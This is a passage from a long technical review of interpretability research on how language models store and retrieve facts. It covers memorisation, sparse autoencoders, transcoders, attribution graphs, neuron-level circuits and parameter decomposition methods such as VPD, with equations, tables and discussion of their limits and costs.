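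Memorisation started early, with the loss on memorised passages separating from the loss on comparable passages within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, a simple classifier could predict with 90.6% accuracy which passages the finished model would memorise, compared with 84.4% using the loss alone. The classifier used only 128 passages, and the researchers simulated updates at saved checkpoints because they could not reconstruct the original training exactly.

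The estimates pointed mostly to the lower layers, and Eichin and colleagues tested the estimates by setting the most influential weights to zero. In Pythia-1B, zeroing at most about 0.002% of the weights stopped the model from reproducing any of the memorised passages, with little damage to its predictions on the comparison passages. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head could have the same effect.

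One head is unlikely to contain all these passages. It may instead do something needed to recite any of them, such as combining nearby tokens. As with entity cells, the experiment therefore doesn't show whether the head stores the passages or only helps the model access them. The test is also easy to fail, because one wrong token is enough. If a model got each token right 90% of the time, independently, it would reproduce all 32 only about 3% of the time. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages that an earlier dataset listed as memorised, probably because of tiny numerical differences.

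Verbatim passages also differ from facts, which a model can express in many ways. This study found memorisation mainly in lower layers, but Merullo and colleagues suppressed it most effectively in late ones. The models and methods differ, but the contrast is another reason not to assume that the best place to disrupt a memory is where it is stored.

### What the researchers had to know

All these methods required surprisingly little knowledge of how the model stores any one fact. ROME requires choosing a token and a layer and treating a matrix as a memory, but gradient descent finds the new value, and nobody has to know what its numbers mean. Guo and colleagues chose the layers, and training determined the rest. The curvature method uses averages over ordinary text and does not identify which memory a direction is used for.

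The experiments support a rough picture in which models look up an athlete's sport mainly in certain layers, and memorised text depends on directions that reasoning largely does not need. They do not explain how those layers turn "Michael" and "Jordan" into "basketball". An edit would be much stronger evidence of understanding if someone worked it out from an explanation of the weights and correctly predicted its side effects, such as which other athletes the model would assign to a different sport. Researchers have begun trying edits by hand using parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into simpler parts.

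## Replacing neurons with learned features

These edits did not require anyone to interpret a neuron. Researchers who want to explain a model have tried training a second network whose units are easier to interpret than the model's neurons. Sparse autoencoders break the model's internal vectors into such units, and transcoders use them to approximate the computation inside an MLP layer. Both methods have found interpretable features related to facts, but it is less clear whether they explain how the model retrieves a fact.

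### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Given one of the model's vectors, $x$, a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_x) + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d$$

Each number in $f$ is the activity of one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat x$. There are many more features than dimensions in $x$. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text without changing it, and train the SAE on the resulting vectors to minimise the average of

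$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the activities of all the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Training doesn't specify what each feature should represent, so researchers label the features afterwards, usually by reading passages in which each one is active.

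The penalty can favour features that the model does not use. Suppose the dictionary has the direction $(1, 0)$ for "American", $(0, 1)$ for "athlete" and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for "American athlete". The SAE can rebuild the vector $(3, 4)$ perfectly from the first two, with activities 3 and 4, or from the combined feature alone, with activity 5. The penalty is $7\lambda$ for the first option and $5\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the combined feature even if the model treats "American" and "athlete" as separate properties.

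A transcoder looks almost the same but has a different task. It reads the input of an MLP layer and has to predict the layer's output:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - (W_d f + b_d) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

A transcoder is therefore also an MLP layer, but it is wider than the original and most of its features are inactive on any one input. We can interpret a feature the same way as the AND gate for Michael Jordan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses one transcoder per layer, trained on up to billions of tokens.

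The difference matters because the Google DeepMind team doubted that SAEs would explain the GELUs between a layer's input and output. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) gives the same problem as a reason to use transcoders. The team also thought that an SAE would have to be extremely wide to have a feature for every athlete. It did not expect an SAE to reveal a layer where the sport suddenly appears, because the accuracy of ordinary probes rises smoothly across layers.

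A transcoder avoids the GELUs by replacing them, so we need to check whether the replacement works like the original. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested this on a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors, one per active neuron. A transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than that of an SAE trained on the same layer's output, and its vectors were 52.6% more similar to the true ones. This is encouraging, but an MLP layer designed to be sparse already has the form that a transcoder assumes, and Pythia's layers may not have that form. *DifFRACT* (2026) found a much smaller difference on an ordinary image generator, where transcoders matched or modestly beat SAEs in all six comparisons.

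### Separating facts about a city

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, ran one of the first tests of SAEs on facts. They tested whether SAE features separate a city's country from its continent. If they do, copying Tokyo's "country" features into a prompt about Paris should make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still place it in Europe. They used 40 cities with single-token names and trained a mask to choose which features to copy.

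They compared four published SAEs with two alternatives. The first copies single coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons although these are not the hidden units of an MLP layer. The second, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses labelled examples to find directions for a chosen property. The table gives the results after layer 1 for changing the country while keeping the continent. The last column shows how much of the model's knowledge of the cities remained when it ran on the SAE's reconstruction, without any copying.

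| Units copied | Country changed | Continent kept | Average | Knowledge after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single coordinates | 96% | 46% | 71% | 100% |
| DAS directions | 94% | 93% | 94% | 100% |
| OpenAI SAE | 95% | 51% | 73% | 95% |
| Apollo SAE, second version | 86% | 33% | 59% | 1% |
| Apollo SAE, first version | 84% | 24% | 54% | 67% |
| Bloom SAE | 49% | 36% | 43% | 56% |

The single-coordinate baseline is weaker than its 71% score suggests. Its mask copied 89% of the coordinates, which almost replaces the whole representation of Paris with that of Tokyo, so the country changed and often the continent did too. The best SAE hardly improved on this baseline.

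DAS did far better, so the two facts seem to occupy separate directions that the SAEs failed to find. Its lead may be somewhat inflated, because the training and test pairs came from the same 40 cities. The experiment also used early SAEs on a model from 2019, and the SAE with the most advanced design came closest to matching DAS.

### Features that mark a familiar name

Two months later, a study of newer models had more success with a simpler property. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that indicate whether a model knows anything about a person or thing. They asked Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each SAE feature at the last token of the name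 by

$$s^{\text{known}} = (\text{share of known entities that activate it}) - (\text{share of unknown entities that activate it})$$

and chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest. They chose an "unknown" feature in the same way. In the 2-billion-parameter model, "Michael Jordan" activated the known-entity feature, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-entity one. The best features were in the middle layers.

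Ferrando and colleagues also showed that the model uses these directions. When they added the unknown-entity direction to the vectors for a question, the chat version of the model declined to answer almost 100% of the time, even when asked about a well-known basketball player. Removing the direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream greatly reduced refusals. The intervention was strong, since the added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own vectors at that point. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model.

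Attention heads that extract attributes attended less to names unfamiliar to the model, and adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to familiar names. The study therefore explains part of what controls extraction in the recall process outlined earlier. But the same known-entity feature activates for both LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*, so it carries no information about which sport anyone plays.

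### Tracing an answer through the model

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for following features from a prompt to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model.

The method uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer $\ell'$ but can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

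$$a^{\ell'} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell'} x^{\ell'}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets activities below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. If $y^\ell$ is the real output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

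The tanh function levels off at 1, so beyond a certain point stronger activity barely increases the penalty, and the penalty approximates the number of active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

To study one prompt, the researchers replace the MLP layers with these features, add error terms that make up the difference from the real model, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The influence of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then $s$'s activity times a weight, $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$. The researchers draw these influences as an attribution graph, remove the weak ones, and group similar features by hand.

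For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for saying a capital, activated features for saying "Austin". The Dallas features also activated the "Austin" features directly.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by swapping one state's features for another's. They ran the same analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas and collected the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that "Texas" is an intermediate step with a clear meaning, even though the prompt never mentions it.

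Lindsey and colleagues also used the graphs to extend the work on familiar names. When asked which sport Michael Batkin, a made-up person, plays, Claude responds that it doesn't know. Features for being unable to answer seem to be active by default in the chat format, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. For Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress these "can't answer" features. When the researchers boosted the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport.

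A real mistake by Claude was also consistent with this explanation. It attributed a famous image recognition paper to the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who did not write it. Some known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. However, activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make it refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be very strong. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

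### The lookup as one box

Ameisen and colleagues also analysed the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in an 18-layer research model, which gave "basketball" a 65% probability. One path ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that made sports in general more likely as the answer. Another ran from "Michael Jordan" to basketball features, which made "basketball" more likely and "football" less likely.

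A single box of this graph contains the step that the Google DeepMind team could not explain. Ameisen and colleagues write that "a complex set of mechanisms" adds information about Jordan at his surname, and they put all the features involved into one group. The group includes features for "Michael", features for other celebrities, and one feature in layer 1 that responds to the pair "Michael Jordan". Other features in the group have several unrelated meanings, and one of these features fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name.

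The Dallas graph has the same gap, though it is less obvious. The arrow from Dallas to Texas represents a stored fact, which the replacement network simplifies to one group of features influencing another. But the graph doesn't show which of the model's neurons make the connection or how they avoid making it for cities in other states.

Arithmetic gives an example of a fuller account of a lookup. Ameisen and colleagues derived the same restriction for sums that the swapped names showed for people. If a feature fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs intermediate features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found that they had mislabelled some features when they relied only on examples from ordinary text. Nobody has an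 equally complete set of cases with a known rule for names, so such mistakes would be harder to notice there.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. They say that when it works, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Follow-up tests take additional time, and these estimates exclude the work of training the transcoder.

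Some of the failures have known causes. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can't show why the model attended to one word instead of another. Error terms have no inputs, so a path that reaches one stops there. The replacement may also compute the right output differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by applying the same disturbance to both. The effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

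### Negative results on practical tasks

In the same month, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had not helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised with tricks absent from the detector's training data. They had expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to work better on new tricks than an ordinary linear probe, which can pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

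Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect even on unfamiliar requests, and a probe on the best single SAE feature did worse. Probes with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar data but did less well on unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The SAEs did help the team notice a flaw in its data, where formatting details such as a closing bracket revealed the answer, though the team thought it could have found this without them.

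The team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, citing its own experiment, other failed applications, and known faults such as missing features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) likewise found that adding SAEs to simple baselines gave no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers report that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a stronger baseline.

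Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that this was not a fair test of whether SAEs find the right concepts. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that transfer better. A member of the team replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had missed the relevant concept. Marks seems right that a linear probe has an advantage whenever labelled examples exist. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against using SAEs for detection than against using them for discovery, and the team still recommended them for investigating unexplained behaviour.

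For stored facts, the result matters mainly because the simple probe worked well. Someone who already knows which property to look for, such as an athlete's sport, may not need an SAE to read it. Researchers have continued to use SAEs for practical tasks. *HalluSAE* (2026) used SAE features to detect false statements by language models and scored 10.1% higher than a rival detector, HaloScope, on familiar data, but only 1.9% higher on unfamiliar data.

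### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Learned features were supposed to be necessary because neurons were too tangled to form small circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenge this. Working mostly at the research organisation Transluce, they compared neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". If $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

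$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the preference when everything outside the circuit is held at its average activity, $m(M)$ is the whole model's preference, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when everything is held at its average activity. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model.

Arora and colleagues made two changes to earlier comparisons of neurons with SAE features. They used an MLP layer's hidden units as its neurons, where earlier work had used the coordinates of the layer's output, and this made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients, the scoring method used for knowledge neurons, with one that treats each non-linearity as a fixed multiplier for a given prompt. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores, and neurons did as well as SAE features.

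Ameisen and colleagues found raw neurons much worse than transcoders, but they selected neurons by how active they were. Arora and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would select neurons by their effect on the answer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) goes further and describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise", although it also discusses features that neurons do not explain.

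Subject-verb agreement follows a rule, so it is a poor guide to memorised facts. A more relevant experiment repeats the question about Dallas. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with a sizeable effect on the answer, then hand-picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. These formed six groups much like Anthropic's, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting just one neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital.

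That neuron acts late, when the model is choosing what kind of answer to give. The neurons closest to the lookup are harder to interpret. The "Dallas" group has two neurons. One responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. Neither is specific to Dallas, so they do not explain how the model recognises the city. The search also kept only neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the top answers. If thousands of neurons each contributed a tiny amount to the lookup, as seems plausible for Pythia, this threshold would exclude them.

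Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They have since built a system called ADAG to group and describe these neurons automatically. They also suggest that newer designs, such as the gated MLPs in Llama, may make neurons sparser. If so, some of the difficulty with Pythia could be specific to older models.

### A readable substitute for the lookup

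Of the three things one might want explained, these tools best explain the content of the representation. Researchers can use them to find that a vector carries "Texas" or "familiar name" without specifying the property in advance, and interventions show that the model uses it. Even here the tools are incomplete, as the tests on cities and harmful requests show. For single neurons, the best results concern the later stages of an answer, and most of the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit still have no clear role.

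An SAE does little to explain the lookup mechanism, and a transcoder provides a substitute for it. A transcoder wide enough to have one feature for every athlete Pythia stores facts about would make each feature an AND gate for a name, with the person's sport among its outputs. This would be a readable record of the facts the layer stores, but it would essentially be the table of names and answers written as a network. It would not explain how Pythia stores those facts in far fewer neurons than there are facts.

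Names that mix those of real players, such as "Tim Jordan", could test how closely a transcoder matches the neurons it replaces. If Pythia's neurons partly confuse these names with real players because they share weights, a transcoder whose features each respond to only one player would miss those errors. A transcoder that predicted the errors correctly would have captured something about how the neurons retrieve facts, as well as the facts themselves.

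## Splitting the weights themselves into parts

While a transcoder replaces an MLP layer with something more readable, parameter decomposition splits the layer's own weight matrices into simpler parts that add up to the originals. This is the most direct current attempt to explain the weights, because every part is a piece of the model itself. If it works for names, researchers should be able to identify the part of a matrix that the model uses for Michael Jordan but not for Tim Duncan.

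### Four requirements

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed the best-known version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), mainly at Goodfire. They want the parts to meet four requirements:

- The parts add up to the model's weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Removing the other parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, does not change the output for that input.
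- Each part is as simple as possible.

The basic part is a rank-one matrix, an outer product like the terms of a linear associative memory, with an input vector $v_c$ as its key and an output vector $u_c$ as its value:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^T$$

There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms that are in superposition.

Any matrix has countless splits of this kind. Here are two for the same matrix:

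$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}}_{A} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}}_{B} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}}_{C} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}}_{D}$$

| Input | Output | From A | From B | From C | From D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
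| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

If the layer receives only these two inputs, A and B are the better split, because only one of them is needed for each input. If the inputs were (1, 1) and (1, −1), C and D would be better for the same reason. The best split therefore depends on both the weights and the text the model processes.

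The third requirement rules out parts that look unnecessary only because they cancel each other. Suppose we add one part that turns (1, 0) into (0, 5) and another that turns it into (0, −5). The parts still add up to the matrix, and removing both new ones leaves the output at (2, 1). But removing only the first changes the output to (2, −4), so both count as needed.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the third requirement with a more extreme example. Someone could invent a separate part for every training example that produces the right output for that example alone, then put the leftover weights into one more part that is never needed. These parts would form a lookup table of the training data, unrelated to how the model works. The requirement excludes this because switching the parts for other examples back on would ruin the output. It is especially important for studying facts, since a real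 model may contain something like a lookup table, and researchers need to distinguish that from a table introduced by the method.

### From APD to VPD

The first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. Each of its components had a value for every weight in the model, so storing a hundred components took a hundred times as much memory as the model. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) followed in June 2025. It introduced the rank-one parts, which take less memory, and trained a second network to predict how necessary each part is on each input. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers and recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model that finds an earlier copy of a token and repeats whatever followed it.

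VPD also uses a network to assign each part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. To test these values, it multiplies each part by a number $m_c$:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^T$$

Here $r_c$ can be any value from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays in full, while one with an importance of 0 may be present to any degree. Training penalises high importance values and any difference between the outputs of the altered and original models.

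SPD chooses $r_c$ at random. VPD does too, but it also uses an optimiser to search for the values of $r_c$ that do the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without this adversarial search, a decomposition could pass the random tests even though some combination of removals made its predictions worse than guessing. They also added a penalty on parts that are needed often, which favours splitting a part that serves two unrelated purposes.

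### A small model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the embedding table. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices. The method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts, and the model needed an average of 205 per token.

The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts switched on. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

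| Parts switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

All the parts together are almost equivalent to the model, but the parts marked as needed leave out much of what the model learned in the last 88% of its training, which could include many of its rarer facts.

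The decomposition meets the third requirement only roughly. The predictions differed from the original ones by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and about 25 after 160 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts matter a great deal.

When the researchers replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output. This held when both methods used the same number of active parts, for all three ways of counting them. Some of this advantage came from training VPD on the model's final predictions. When transcoders were trained on these too, the best ones beat VPD, with one increasing the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. However, these transcoders depended on the conditions they were trained under. Those trained on undisturbed inputs increased the loss by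 2.9 to 3.5 when each layer received the errors of earlier ones, while VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 across conditions.

The parts were also about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features, once the researchers ignored very low importance values. To test interpretability, they gave a language model several passages in which a part was needed and one in which it was not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Giving VPD up to eight times as many parts barely changed how many it used, while the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. Transcoders tend to split a broad feature into narrower ones when the dictionary is larger, which VPD apparently doesn't do.

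But different VPD runs found rather different parts. When the researchers matched each rank-one part to the most similar one from a run with another random seed, the average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. They suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. In that case, "the part for Michael Jordan" may belong to only one of several ways to divide the same weights.

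### Pronouns, brackets and emoticons

The two detailed case studies concern grammar and punctuation. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. In one path, MLP parts in the first layer respond to "princess" and produce an output associated with women, which attention in the last layer carries to "lost". Another path starts from the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. Six parts from these two paths are enough to raise the probability of "her" to 0.895.

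Adversarial search over the remaining parts reduced the probability to less than 0.0005, so the six-part circuit is not a complete explanation. A circuit that withstood the search much better had 150 parts, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand all of them. They think the six-part circuit passed the easier test, without adversarial search, because no other paths were favouring different words. Many published circuits have passed only the easier test, so they may be incomplete in the same way.

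The other case study examines how the model closes the bracket in "< u , v". The model gives ">" a probability of 0.547, and removing two MLP parts lowers this to 0.046. It then ranks other closing marks higher, so it still seems to represent that a bracket is open but not which kind.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand to make it complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". They found six parts in the third layer's MLP that responded almost exclusively to the first character of an emoticon. In one of these, they replaced the output vector with a large vector in the direction for the letter "o". Unlike in ROME, a person chose the new weights based on an interpretation of the old ones.

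This worked, but a small trained change to the same matrix, fitted to 947 examples, had fewer side effects for the same success. When fitted to 10 examples, the trained change disturbed text near emoticons less but other text more. The researchers describe their example as cherry-picked, since the model happened to have a few parts used only for emoticons.

### A test on two athletes

Bushnaq and colleagues did not test whether VPD can explain the recall of facts. Their closest example was the association between "princess" and women, which the model can infer from a single word without combining a first name and a surname. One of the MLP parts involved also responded in unrelated contexts, including scientific ones.

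Christensen and Smith had used the earlier method, SPD, to decompose GPT-2 small on just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model needed 96 parts in total. In the first MLP layer, two parts were active only for Bryant, one at "obe" and one at "Bryant", and a third was active only at "Woods". Removing either athlete's directions from the original weights made the model much less likely to predict that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other athlete. They also checked the edits on 100 unrelated statements. After the edits, the model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

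Christensen and Smith suggest they may have found where the network stores these facts, but the experiment is too small to establish that. The method had to explain only two sentences, so it did not need to separate Bryant from other basketball players, or recognising his name from recalling his sport. The model also needs its first MLP layer for almost everything it does, and removing the whole layer destroys its predictions.

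Decomposing a model on so few examples also allows what the researchers call cheating, where the method writes a new, simpler mechanism into weights that the examples do not use. For example, a few parts in the last layer might just output "golf". To discourage this, the researchers replaced only a random subset of layers at a time, so a made-up mechanism had to work alongside the original weights. SPD also lacks the adversarial search that later exposed incomplete explanations in VPD's case studies.

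### What a dense lookup would look like

A layer can have a sparse split even if it stores its facts densely, with every weight contributing to thousands of them. The Hebbian memory described earlier is an example, because its matrix is a sum of rank-one terms, one for each fact. The method could therefore find one part per fact, or one per person if each value vector encodes several facts about someone, and only one part would be needed at a time.

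Adversarial removal could make the method reject this correct split. Recall from the memory works only because the cross-talk from other facts mostly cancels. With 50,000 facts whose keys and values are random vectors of length 1 in 2,560 dimensions, the right value scores about 1, with cross-talk of around 0.09. Removing half of the other parts at random leaves the cross-talk at about that level. But removing only the parts whose cross-talk raises the right value's score would lower that score by about 6, so the memory would no longer recall the fact.

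Bushnaq and colleagues recognise this problem for circuits in superposition. They keep the search from tailoring its removals to one input, for example by applying the same removals to every passage in a batch. They do not know how much resistance to adversarial removal a good decomposition should have. For densely stored facts, how much resistance is required could determine whether the method finds one part per person or marks many parts as necessary for every name.

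An MLP layer is harder to explain than a single matrix. In the effective model of Pythia, the layer's first matrix might split into parts that each read one name, such as "Michael" or "Jordan". The second might split into parts that each respond to one person's pattern of neuron activity and write facts about that person, as in the constructed memories. Looking up Michael Jordan's sport would then need only three parts, all with clear meanings. But the neurons between the matrices would combine the two names into one person, and the parts alone would not explain why Michael Jordan and Michael Duncan produce different patterns there.

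Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their graphs show how strongly one part affects another on a given input, but not how the neurons compute the result. They hope the interactions will be simple, because unrelated circuits work better if they don't interfere with each other. Their example is an MLP layer that both looks up the Eiffel Tower's city and does arithmetic on months. In a rough measurement of how often parts strongly drive the same neurons at the same time, most pairs overlapped little. The argument doesn't apply to names, though, because "Michael" and "Jordan" have to interact for the lookup to work.

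A decomposition with one part per person would also be a very long explanation. Each part of a Pythia MLP matrix consists of 2,560 + 10,240 = 12,800 numbers, and the whole matrix has 26 million, so a decomposition with more than 2,048 parts contains more numbers than the matrix. Having one part per person would resemble having a transcoder with a feature for every athlete, except that the parts would be real pieces of the weights. Researchers could use them to calculate which people the model is likely to confuse.

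There may also be no sparse split, with every name needing thousands of parts that have no clear meaning. The published VPD results cannot settle this. The second MLP matrix in each layer had at most 3,584 parts, so the main run could have given separate parts in these matrices to no more than about 14,000 people and things. Runs that allowed more parts did not use more, but the researchers counted only parts that were active at least once per million tokens, which would exclude those for obscure people. Leaving out parts for such people would also barely change the average loss. A useful first step would be to run VPD on a constructed memory whose correct split is known. If VPD could not find one part per fact there, its failure on a real model would be only weak evidence that the model has no such parts.

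### Larger models

The VPD model probably stores too few facts about athletes for a test like the one on Pythia 2.8B, which is about 40 times larger. VPD also takes a lot of compute for a model this small. Based on its published dimensions, the network that predicts each part's importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested VPD on single matrices from three larger models and compared it with its own method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD). In ASPD, one sparse set of features must both reconstruct the residual stream and determine which parts of the matrix are switched on. The table shows how often a language model picked out the odd passage in a test like the one described above, where guessing scores 20%.

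| Matrix | VPD | ASPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first MLP layer | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B, a middle MLP layer | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention | 22% | 57% |

VPD's parts were also no better than random ones at changing a chosen feature in Qwen without disturbing others, while ASPD's were 6.7 times better. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to VPD, because Bushnaq and colleagues used it on a whole model and it needs a lot of tuning. But when VPD was also trained to reproduce the matrix's own output, as ASPD is, its scores on the two larger models rose only to 25% and 24%.

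ASPD achieves this by dropping the original losses that make the parts add up to the weights and keep the output stable when unused parts are removed. Cao and colleagues found that these losses had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. Without them, the parts only have to reproduce what the matrix does on ordinary text. This makes ASPD more like a transcoder, which the researchers describe as a special case of their approach. Its parts may be readable without being the pieces the model uses.

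One of their examples, from an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, is closer to factual knowledge. A part that responds to NBC, ABC and Fox connects strongly to another that is active in news-related text in general. This suggests a step from particular organisations to what they have in common. The parts can be coarser than Cao and colleagues hoped. In an attention head, they found a part for "token following a name" rather than something as specific as "token after John".

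### Training with sparse weights

Researchers could also train models whose weights are easier to read from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025) by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a simple task did not require, and the remaining circuits were often small enough for a person to follow, with neurons that matched natural concepts.

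At a given size, a model with fewer non-zero weights predicts text less well. Larger models improve this trade-off between sparsity and capability, but the OpenAI team found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The team also reported early attempts to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones.

Facts may be a particularly hard case for this approach. In the efficient memories described earlier, each neuron's output weights combine contributions from every stored fact, which a neuron with only a few non-zero weights cannot do. A weight-sparse model would therefore have to store facts in some other way. Finding a readable lookup in such a model would show that a language model can store facts readably, but not that Pythia does. To measure how much sparsity reduces capacity, researchers could train sparse and dense models on the same artificial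 biographies and compare how many facts each retains.

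## What the work has cost and what it has returned

Whether researchers should keep trying to explain stored facts depends partly on the resources the work takes. Few teams have published those figures, and the ones that did used units that are hard to compare, such as months of staff time, petabytes of data and steps of training.

### Disclosed effort

The athlete study gives the clearest figure for labour. The Google DeepMind team estimated that the whole project, which began with a two-week sprint, took the equivalent of one person working full-time for about six to seven months. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on it throughout, while others joined for the sprint, maintained the software or gave advice. The total presumably includes the experiments on networks trained only to memorise. The team does not seem to have published its computing costs.

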